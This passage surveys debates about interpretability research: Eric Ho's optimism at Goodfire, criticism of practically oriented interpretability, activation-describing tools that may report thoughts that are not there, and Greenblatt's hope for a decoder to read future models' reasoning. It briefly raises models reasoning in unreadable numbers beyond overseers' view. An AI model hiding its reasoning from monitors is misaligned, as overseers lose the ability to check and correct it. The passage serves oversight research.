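In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho drew the opposite lesson from biology to the one Shlegeris drew. Ho argued that biologists have learned a great deal from indirect and imperfect measurements, whereas people studying a network can see every number in it and repeat any experiment. He guessed that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time, and concluded that it was too early to give up. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a stake in this conclusion, though Ho also wrote that success was "not guaranteed".

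The shift toward practical goals also drew objections. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that much of the field no longer aspired to solve misalignment, and saw the new approach as another step in that direction. In 2026 a critic argued that judging research by practical results crowds out understanding, citing tools that use one language model to describe another's activations in words. These tools may score well on a task but can also describe thoughts that aren't there, and no one can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

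Greenblatt thinks a tool of this general kind may be one of the better ambitious research projects to try. On Redwood Research's podcast, he worried that future models might reason in lists of numbers that nobody can read instead of in English. He wanted researchers to train a decoder that would recover the options such a model had considered and why it chose one of them. He doubted that existing mechanistic interpretability work was aimed at this problem, and wondered whether Redwood had become too cautious about ambitious research since giving up interpretability.
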